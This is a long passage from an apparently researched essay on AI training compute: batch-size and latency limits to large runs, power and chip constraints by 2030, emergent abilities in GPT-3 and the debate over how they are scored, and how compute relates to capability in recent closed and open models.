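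In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the critical batch size grew with the number of tokens to the power 0.47. Under the Chinchilla rule, tokens grow with the square root of compute, so the critical batch size grows with compute to the power 0.235, which is between the two earlier rules. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* uses the new rule in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's model.

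| Assumed growth of the batch | Power of compute | Efficient limit, dense models on H100s |
|---|---|---|
| From the reducible loss | 0.17 | 2 × 10^28 FLOP |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.235 | 3 × 10^30 FLOP |
| DeepSeek | 0.33 | 3 × 10^33 FLOP |

The middle row depends on a long extrapolation. A run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP would use about 260 trillion tokens, over 10,000 times the compute-optimal amount for the largest model Zhang and colleagues trained. The formula being extrapolated is also uncertain. Epoch AI gives the critical batch as 17.75 × D^0.47 tokens, while *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives the same exponent with a factor of 22.91. For 260 trillion tokens, the first version gives 106 million tokens and the second 136 million.

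Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured how the critical batch size changes during a training run. They trained saved checkpoints of two open models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes and looked for the largest batch that did not noticeably raise the loss. The critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens. The curves looked similar for both models. By starting with a small batch and doubling it twice, they trained the smaller model to a slightly lower loss than the original run with 43 per cent fewer updates. Meta raised Llama 3's batch size in much the same way.

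This study weakens the case for the 1/6 rule. McCandlish and colleagues' theory estimates the critical batch size from the noise in the gradients, and for these models the estimate was several orders of magnitude too low. But the plateau also makes the faster rule risky to extrapolate. If the critical batch size stops rising partway through a run, longer training may not keep raising it at the rate Zhang and colleagues found. Merrill and colleagues say it is unclear whether the two results are compatible.

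Work from 2026 has not settled how large a batch can usefully be. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) trained a small model on 10.4 billion tokens with batches of 256,000 to 2 million tokens, and the best losses across batch sizes differed by no more than 0.004. Zhang and colleagues' rule puts the critical batch size for that much text at about 900,000 tokens, so the true limit may depend on the optimiser. The hypersphere paper did not test other amounts of text because of the cost. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) fits a formula that covers both the best batch size and the diminishing returns beyond it, which no earlier formula did.

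### The bound with DeepSeek-V3's numbers

Actual batches are already much larger than the 4 million tokens in the formula. DeepSeek-V3's speed and its 19.9-second steps imply a batch of 63 million tokens. That is more than twice what Zhang and colleagues' rule gives for V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens, and nearly four times the plateau that Merrill and colleagues measured. Either mixtures of experts can be trained efficiently with larger batches than dense models, or DeepSeek accepted some loss of efficiency. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed the former in their simulation, with the efficient batch size growing in proportion to the square root of E, but they had no direct evidence for this.

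The following calculation is not in their paper. V3 has 61 layers, so its batch contains about 1.03 million tokens per layer, compared with 40,000 in the original example. It has 18 times as many total parameters as active ones, and it trained on 22 tokens per total parameter, close to the 20 that the formula assumes. With these numbers, the latency bound for efficient runs becomes

2 × 1/(960 × 18.1) × (1.03 × 10^6 × 8.64 × 10^11)² = 9 × 10^31 FLOP

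where 8.64 × 10^11 is three months divided by 9 microseconds, and the 2 converts multiply-accumulates into FLOP. The result is 37 times the bound for the dense example. The larger batch and smaller depth raise the bound 665-fold, and the sparsity then divides it by 18.

This bound is not a forecast. A model at the bound would have 3.7 quadrillion parameters in only 61 layers, and nobody knows how well such a shallow model would learn. V3 also needs more steps per layer than the simplified model, because it must calculate attention and exchange tokens between experts twice. If that tripled the minimum time per layer, the bound would fall to 10^31 FLOP. The bandwidth limit is harder to adjust because it assumes each server can hold a piece of a matrix 26,400 wide, and V3's experts measure only 7,168 by 2,048.

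The recalculation does show that developers can raise the 2 × 10^31 FLOP ceiling on the same hardware by choosing wider, shallower models or larger batches, as long as the models still learn well. There is even less evidence on depth than on batch size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph had to infer from the models that Hoffmann's group trained how depth increases, and that group never tested whether shallower models would have done as well.

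### Power and chips by 2030

In a separate 2024 analysis, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run feasible by 2030, given latency and the supply of power, chips and data. It assumed that a run lasts two to nine months and that one company can use roughly 10 to 40 per cent of the available supply.

| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
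| Power across US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible, with power as the first constraint and chip production as the second. Its power estimate starts from Llama 3 405B, which was trained on 16,000 chips that needed about 27 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times as large as that one. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. With those changes, the larger run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3 405B, or about 6 gigawatts.

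Epoch AI's central estimate was that the largest company could gather about 8 gigawatts across several US sites. New gas plants take less than two years to build and would add fairly little to the cost of the chips. But transmission lines usually take about ten years, and new power stations have recently waited five years to connect to the grid.

The bottlenecks for chips were high-bandwidth memory and the packaging process that joins it to the processor. Epoch AI expected production to grow by 30 to 100 per cent a year. In its central case, this would supply about 100 million H100 equivalents for one training run, enough for 9 × 10^29 FLOP.

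The data estimate includes images and video. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text. A run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP would need about half of it, while the dense run at the latency bound would need 17 times as much. Model-generated text could add to the supply, but Epoch AI did not include it.

Epoch AI's latency range is close to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's bound, although it rests on different assumptions. Epoch AI counted at least 110 microseconds of delay per layer and update, and up to 400 when chips in different servers exchange results, compared with 36 in their formula. It offset these longer delays by assuming a batch of 60 million tokens, the size suggested for GPT-4, and runs of up to nine months.

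### When utilisation falls

Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is ten times the point at which dense training on H100s becomes inefficient. The two estimates are compatible, partly because they assume different training durations. The efficient limit grows with the square of training time, so extending a run from three months to nine raises it from 1.9 × 10^28 to 1.7 × 10^29 FLOP. Faster links between servers, or batch sizes that grow as quickly as Zhang and colleagues found, would raise it past Epoch AI's figure.

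A developer can also go beyond the efficient limit and accept lower utilisation. Each added chip still increases the total output while bandwidth is the bottleneck, but adds nothing once latency is. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that in the bandwidth-limited range, utilisation falls with the number of chips to the power −1/4 or −1/3, so ten times the output would take 22 to 32 times as many chips.

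These losses worsen the shortages of power and chips. If 6.4 million H100s can train a dense model with 2 × 10^28 FLOP in three months, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP in the same time would need 140 to 200 million H100s, more than Epoch AI's central estimate of the supply. Epoch AI did not include this effect because it assumed a level of utilisation instead of calculating it from data movement. A developer short of chips would have good reason to train for longer or buy better links.

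The largest published estimates for actual training runs are about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, although closed developers rarely disclose their compute and may have trained with more. The efficient limit for H100s is 40 times higher, Epoch AI's estimate for 2030 is 400 times higher, and the latency bound is over 40,000 times higher. If training compute keeps growing four- to fivefold a year, runs would reach the H100 limit in two to three years and the latency bound in about seven. Developers may run out of money before then, since Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that a run of 10^30 FLOP on H100s would cost more than a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices.

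## GPT-3 and after: how available compute decides which capabilities are seen

The limits on training runs also limit what researchers can observe, because they can only test models that have been trained. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-3 (2020) in eight sizes on the same amount of text, and the largest could do several things that the other seven could barely do.

### Eight sizes of GPT-3

For *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens each. By the budget equation, the largest took 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP and the next largest, with 13 billion parameters, took 2.3 × 10^22. Meta's Llama 3 cluster could do the same work in about 13 hours for the largest model and about one hour for the next largest.

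The group tested the models by few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains worked examples of a task (50 for arithmetic) followed by a new problem for the model to complete. The weights do not change. The group used 2,000 problems for each kind of arithmetic and counted an answer only if it was exactly right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two kinds of addition, a puzzle in which the model must remove symbols inserted between the letters of a word, and TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions.

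| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition | Removing symbols | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 7.0 |
| 350 million | 4.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 16.3 |
| 760 million | 3.5 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 26.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5 | 0.6 | 4.2 | 32.1 |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9 | 0.8 | 6.6 | 42.3 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9 | 0.9 | 11.0 | 51.6 |
| 13 billion | 55.5 | 8.4 | 27.3 | 57.5 |
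| 175 billion | 100.0 | 80.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 |

TriviaQA scores rise with each increase in model size, so a team with only the smaller models could have guessed that a larger one would do better. But on three-digit addition, a team that could train models only up to 6.7 billion parameters would have seen six scores below 1 per cent and reasonably concluded that such models can't add three-digit numbers.

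Better prompting would not have changed that conclusion. Without any worked examples, the largest model got 34.2 per cent of the three-digit sums right, four times as many as the 13-billion-parameter model did with 50 examples. Memorisation explains little of this, since Brown and colleagues found only 17 of the 2,000 addition problems in the training text. The model often went wrong by failing to carry a 1, which suggests it was attempting the calculation.

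The table has no models between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the results do not show at what size in that range three-digit addition becomes reliable, or how suddenly. Each of the first seven models is two to three times as large as the one before, but the eighth is 13 times as large as the seventh.

### Emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of similar cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. Scores stay close to chance until training compute reaches some threshold, then rise well above chance. The table gives a few of these thresholds.

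| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, helped by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 9 × 10^19 |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Maths word problems, helped by step-by-step reasoning | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| MMLU exam questions, 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
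| MMLU exam questions, 30 subjects | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5 × 10^23 |
| Deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

These thresholds mark the first clear rise above chance, which can be far from useful performance. GPT-3 reaches the threshold for three-digit addition at 13 billion parameters, where it gets 8.4 per cent of the sums right. Wei and colleagues also stress that the threshold for an ability is not fixed, because better text or better training could lower it.

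### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo objected in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the models, an argument summarised in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025). If the probability of getting each step right rises smoothly with scale, a score that gives credit only for a perfect answer can stay near zero and then rise sharply. When they plotted the same models using continuous measures, such as the loss, most of the curves became smooth.

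If a model gets each token of a ten-token answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

| Probability per token | Loss per token | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90% |

When a model's accuracy on each part of an answer rises from 0.5 to 0.8, its score on a test that counts only whole answers barely changes, even though the improvement is large. The smaller improvement from 0.8 to 0.99 raises the score by 79 points. Small tests are even less likely to show early progress. A model that gets 0.1 per cent of answers right will most likely get none right on a test of 100 questions, so its published score is zero and doesn't show the progress it has made.

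The same reasoning applies to GPT-3's three-digit addition. If the model gets each digit right independently, the cube root of its score gives its accuracy per digit. This is only a rough estimate, since carrying links the digits. Accuracy per digit is 11 per cent for the smallest model, close to guessing, then 21 per cent at 6.7 billion parameters, 44 at 13 billion and 93 at 175 billion. The last step looks much less dramatic this way, at about 13 points per doubling of model size. But the curve still bends upward at 6.7 billion parameters. Accuracy per digit rose only about ten points across the first six models, then 23 points when the model roughly doubled in size to 13 billion.

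OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) had already reported that loss on the correct answer falls steadily with size in the GPT-3 family, both for arithmetic and for questions about the first two presidents of the United States. The models' answers still changed in stages. Tiny models gave no significant probability to the right name. Larger ones recognised that the question was about a president but favoured George Washington for both questions, and only still larger ones got both right. The loss can fall smoothly while the answer changes suddenly, because the answer changes when one name's probability overtakes the other's.

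Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They found that the loss on six emergent tasks fell even in small models whose scores were close to random. But they argued that the lack of partial credit can't be the whole explanation, since abilities also emerge on multiple-choice tasks, which don't require a long answer. They also could not predict from the falling loss at what scale the score would start to rise.

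### Abilities that follow the training loss

Multiple-choice scoring is also all-or-nothing, so a small shift in probability can turn a wrong choice into a right one. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) therefore tested the objection on MMLU and on C-Eval, another multiple-choice test, with two continuous measures. One is the probability the model gives to the correct option. The other is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal values (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others).

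Suppose a model answering a four-option question gives the correct option a probability of 30 per cent and the others 40, 20 and 10 per cent. It chooses wrongly, and its Brier score is 0.70. If the 30 and the 40 are swapped, it chooses correctly, and its Brier score falls to 0.50. Accuracy on this question jumps from 0 to 100 per cent, while the Brier score moves only part of the way to its best value, zero.

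Across checkpoints saved during training, all three measures stayed flat until the pre-training loss fell below a certain value, then improved together. The paper therefore defines an ability as emergent if it is absent in models with a higher loss and present in models with a lower one. This definition does not depend on model size. A small model can also acquire the ability if its developer trains it on enough text to reach the same loss.

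A loss threshold still translates into a compute threshold. Under the scaling law from Hoffmann's group, lowering the reducible loss by 10 per cent takes about 1.9 times the compute, and halving it takes 64 times. A developer might therefore need only a slightly larger cluster to reach one ability, while another might be out of reach for years.

Some small experiments also find jumps in ability that scoring cannot explain. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models on addition, changed only the random seed between runs, and tested them on longer sums than they had trained on. The results formed two separate clusters, even when the researchers replaced exact matching with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token of each answer. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies a retrieval problem that requires a minimum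 number of layers at a given difficulty, however the answers are scored. The largest version of GPT-3 has 96 layers and the next largest has 40, so depth could explain some differences between them, though nobody has traced GPT-3's arithmetic ability to this cause. If many useful abilities require a minimum depth, developers cannot avoid the latency bound by building ever shallower models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo accepted that some real discontinuities could exist. Other researchers doubt that the abilities are separate skills. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Lu and colleagues, who attribute them to a combination of learning from examples in the prompt, memory and knowledge of language. The symbol puzzle fits this explanation quite well, since the largest GPT-3 solved 67 per cent of the puzzles with examples but 8 per cent without. The survey *Emergent Abilities in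 Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if a finer measure shows it growing continuously. *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes the suddenness as contested in October 2026.

The scoring objection seems to explain much of GPT-3's jump in arithmetic, and it is useful for forecasting. Meta used the probability of correct answers to forecast Llama 3 405B's test scores, but needed data from the larger Llama 2 models to convert that probability into scores. A team whose models all score at chance has no such data, so it can see the probability rise without knowing when scores will improve.

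### What a missing ability can mean

Researchers can only observe abilities at scales where somebody has trained a model, and this biases what they conclude from failures. If no existing model can do a task, the reason may be the method, the training text, the test or too little compute, and the failure looks the same in each case.

This happened with Word in Context, the word-meaning test in the table of thresholds. GPT-3 scored no better than chance. Brown and colleagues suspected the training objective or the model's design, which reads text only from left to right, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Chinchilla also failed the test. PaLM, which also reads from left to right, then scored above chance with 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's compute. It did significantly better than a 62-billion-parameter PaLM that Google had trained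 with about as much compute as GPT-3, without the changes OpenAI had proposed. Because the two PaLM models belong to the same family, scale is the most likely explanation, but nobody had a model large enough to test it between 2020 and 2022.

Not every failure should be blamed on limited compute, though. None of the eight GPT-3 models could reliably reverse the letters of a word, and even the largest succeeded in only 0.4 per cent of cases. Brown and colleagues note that the model receives text as tokens averaging about 0.7 words each, so it does not receive individual letters directly. The eight near-zero scores cannot show whether more compute would overcome this. On the truthfulness test TruthfulQA, even the largest GPT-3 scored at chance level, but the questions were deliberately chosen to be ones that GPT-3 models got wrong.

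The testing method held down scores on LAMBADA, which requires a model to predict the last word of a passage, but the slow progress was blamed on the limits of compute. Bisk and colleagues noted in 2020 that doubling the size of the best model had improved the record by only 1.5 per cent, and argued that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was the wrong approach. GPT-3 then raised the record from 68.0 to 86.4 per cent. Its version with only 2.7 billion parameters reached 78.1 per cent, well above the previous record holder, which had 17 billion. GPT-3 could infer from the few-shot examples that the answer had to be exactly one word, which had been unclear in earlier tests. The better prompt therefore accounted for the gain up to 78.1 per cent, and the larger model for the rest.

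Chance can also hide an ability. If the two clusters in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* also occur in large models, a developer who trains only one model at a scale where 30 per cent of runs acquire an ability would have a 70 per cent chance of missing it. Researchers can repeat small experiments with many seeds, but developers rarely pay to repeat a frontier run.

An ability that requires more training compute than the largest known runs used, but no more than Epoch AI considered feasible by 2030, would be missing from every published model today. In 2022, Wei and colleagues counted dozens of tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance. They called these tasks the prime candidates for future emergence.

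### Reaching the same ability with less compute

Better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability. Wei and colleagues list GPT-3 as rising above chance on MMLU at 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Three years after GPT-3, the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's first LLaMA model used a quarter of that compute, 7.8 × 10^22 FLOP, and scored 46.9 per cent, far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

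A specialised method can lower the threshold much further. Writing out intermediate steps on a "scratchpad" started to help with eight-digit addition in a model trained with 9 × 10^19 FLOP. GPT-3's training used about 3,500 times as much compute, but it got only 9 to 10 per cent of five-digit problems right. The comparison favours the small model, because its developers had trained it specifically for such sums, while GPT-3 had only seen examples in the prompt. Still, a team with a few chips could have seen a model do long addition in 2021 if it had known the method.

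The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, is the best available comparison of general ability. The compute figures in the table are estimates by Epoch AI, which marks those for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 129.1 |
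| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 139.9 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 137.7 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and scored seven points higher with less than a sixth of the compute. It also beat Llama 3.1 405B with less than a tenth of that model's compute, although US export rules had slowed the links between DeepSeek's chips. R1, which was made by training V3 further with reinforcement learning, scored almost seven points higher than V3 with about 6 per cent more training compute, by Epoch AI's count.

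These savings look larger than they are for two reasons. Reasoning models such as R1 and GPT-5 generate a lot of text before they reach a result, so part of the compute moves from training to use. Some developers also train on answers from stronger models, as Prime Intellect did when it used text written by DeepSeek-R1 for INTELLECT-3. A training run of that kind depends on an earlier run that used more compute, so it is not a measure of the compute needed to reach the ability first.

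### Methods that help only large models

Some methods help only once a model is large enough. Wei and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting, which leads a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, beat ordinary prompting only from about 10^23 FLOP of training compute. Training on tasks phrased as instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and improved performance only at about the same amount of compute.

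The few-shot format for LAMBADA similarly lowered the smallest GPT-3 model's score from 42.7 to 22.0 per cent and raised the largest model's from 76.2 to 86.4. A team that tried any of these methods on a small model would have seen no gain or a loss, and would probably have dropped it. Compute therefore limits which methods researchers discover as well as which abilities they see. Chain-of-thought reasoning is now central to the models that developers train with reinforcement learning.

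Such thresholds can shift too. Soon after the first results on instruction tuning, Sanh and colleagues got the same benefit from smaller models with a different architecture, so the first threshold partly reflected how one group had built and trained its models.

This dependence on scale makes it harder to estimate how much compute better methods save. The LAMBADA format makes performance worse at 125 million parameters but much better at 175 billion. Small experiments may therefore greatly underestimate how much compute a method saves for frontier models, and a method that saves compute at the frontier may save none for a university with eight chips.

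### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Until 2025, ranking OpenAI's main models by pre-training compute also ranked them by ability. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each new GPT had been roughly 100 times larger than the last, and GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used about a sixth as much compute as GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier, but GPT-5 scored 12 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

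GPT-4.5 performed about as well as earlier scaling predicted, or slightly better, according to *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* by the blogger tmychow. He or she estimated how test scores rise with pre-training compute from eight Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, then extrapolated the trend from GPT-4. Meta released the eight models within eight months, so differences in method should matter little. The calculation assumed that GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute, but Epoch AI's figures imply 18 times, which would make GPT-4.5 look less impressive.

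Other kinds of training had become cheaper ways for OpenAI to improve a model. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, and saw this as a disaster. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes GPT-5's smaller training run to OpenAI's focus on post-training, the stage after pre-training that includes reinforcement learning. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once the company had worked out how to scale post-training productively.

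These figures cover only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's total development compute, including experiments, was probably higher than GPT-4.5's, because OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5's smaller final run therefore does not prove that a company with less hardware could have produced the model, because such a company might also have needed the experiments to find out what to run.

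The table shows exceptions besides GPT-5. Grok 4 used almost eight times GPT-5's compute and scored slightly lower, and DeepSeek-R1 roughly matched GPT-4.5 with a hundredth of the compute. Within a family of models trained with the same recipe, such as GPT-3 or Llama 3, more compute still predicts a better model.

### How far open models lag

Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, usually have fewer chips than the leading closed companies. This difference in compute may partly explain why open models lag behind closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that since January the best open models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

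For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the open model with the highest ECI and looked for the latest date on which the best existing model was not significantly better. It recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples. Requiring a strictly higher ECI instead would have given a lag of six months. An earlier estimate for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months.

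Epoch AI expects its method to understate the gap between open and closed models. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers optimise more for the public ones, and closed companies sometimes hold back their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares separate sets of public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that outside companies may run open models badly, which would exaggerate the gap on private tests. Later results in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* show a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven months for visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

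None of these estimates isolates the effect of compute, because open and closed developers also differ in their training text, their methods and their reasons for releasing a model. Two days before GPT-5, OpenAI released an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that scored nine points lower on the ECI. OpenAI had enough chips to train GPT-5, so that gap reflects what the company chose to release openly. Five months after GPT-5's release, Kimi K2.5 came within two points of it with about a tenth of the estimated compute. If open developers can learn from published methods or from the answers of closed models, the delay may mostly reflect how long copying takes, and it could stay short even if the gap in compute widened.

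### What closed developers do not publish

The comparison between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 relied on outside estimates of training compute, but newer closed models lack even those. Developers have not published the training compute of their 2026 frontier models. Epoch AI's table from May gives ECI scores but no compute figures for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table lists 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model from the same spring, and anyone can check that figure from the published parameter and token counts.

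GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, eight points more than GPT-5. OpenAI could have achieved this with the 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP estimated for GPT-5 and better methods, or with 10^27 FLOP and few new ideas. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at the speed Meta measured for Llama 3 would need 19 days for the smaller run and more than nine months for the larger one. If better methods explain the gain, competitors with much smaller clusters could match GPT-5.5 once they learned those methods, but if compute explains it, they would have to wait for more hardware or a method that needs less compute.

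Outsiders therefore can't say how much of the progress in 2026 came from larger runs, or how close those runs were to the limits of their hardware. They also can't tell whether an ability that only closed models have requires a certain amount of compute. Comparing models of several sizes trained by the same recipe, as Brown and colleagues did with GPT-3, would help answer this, but a closed developer would have to publish both the compute and the scores of its smaller models.
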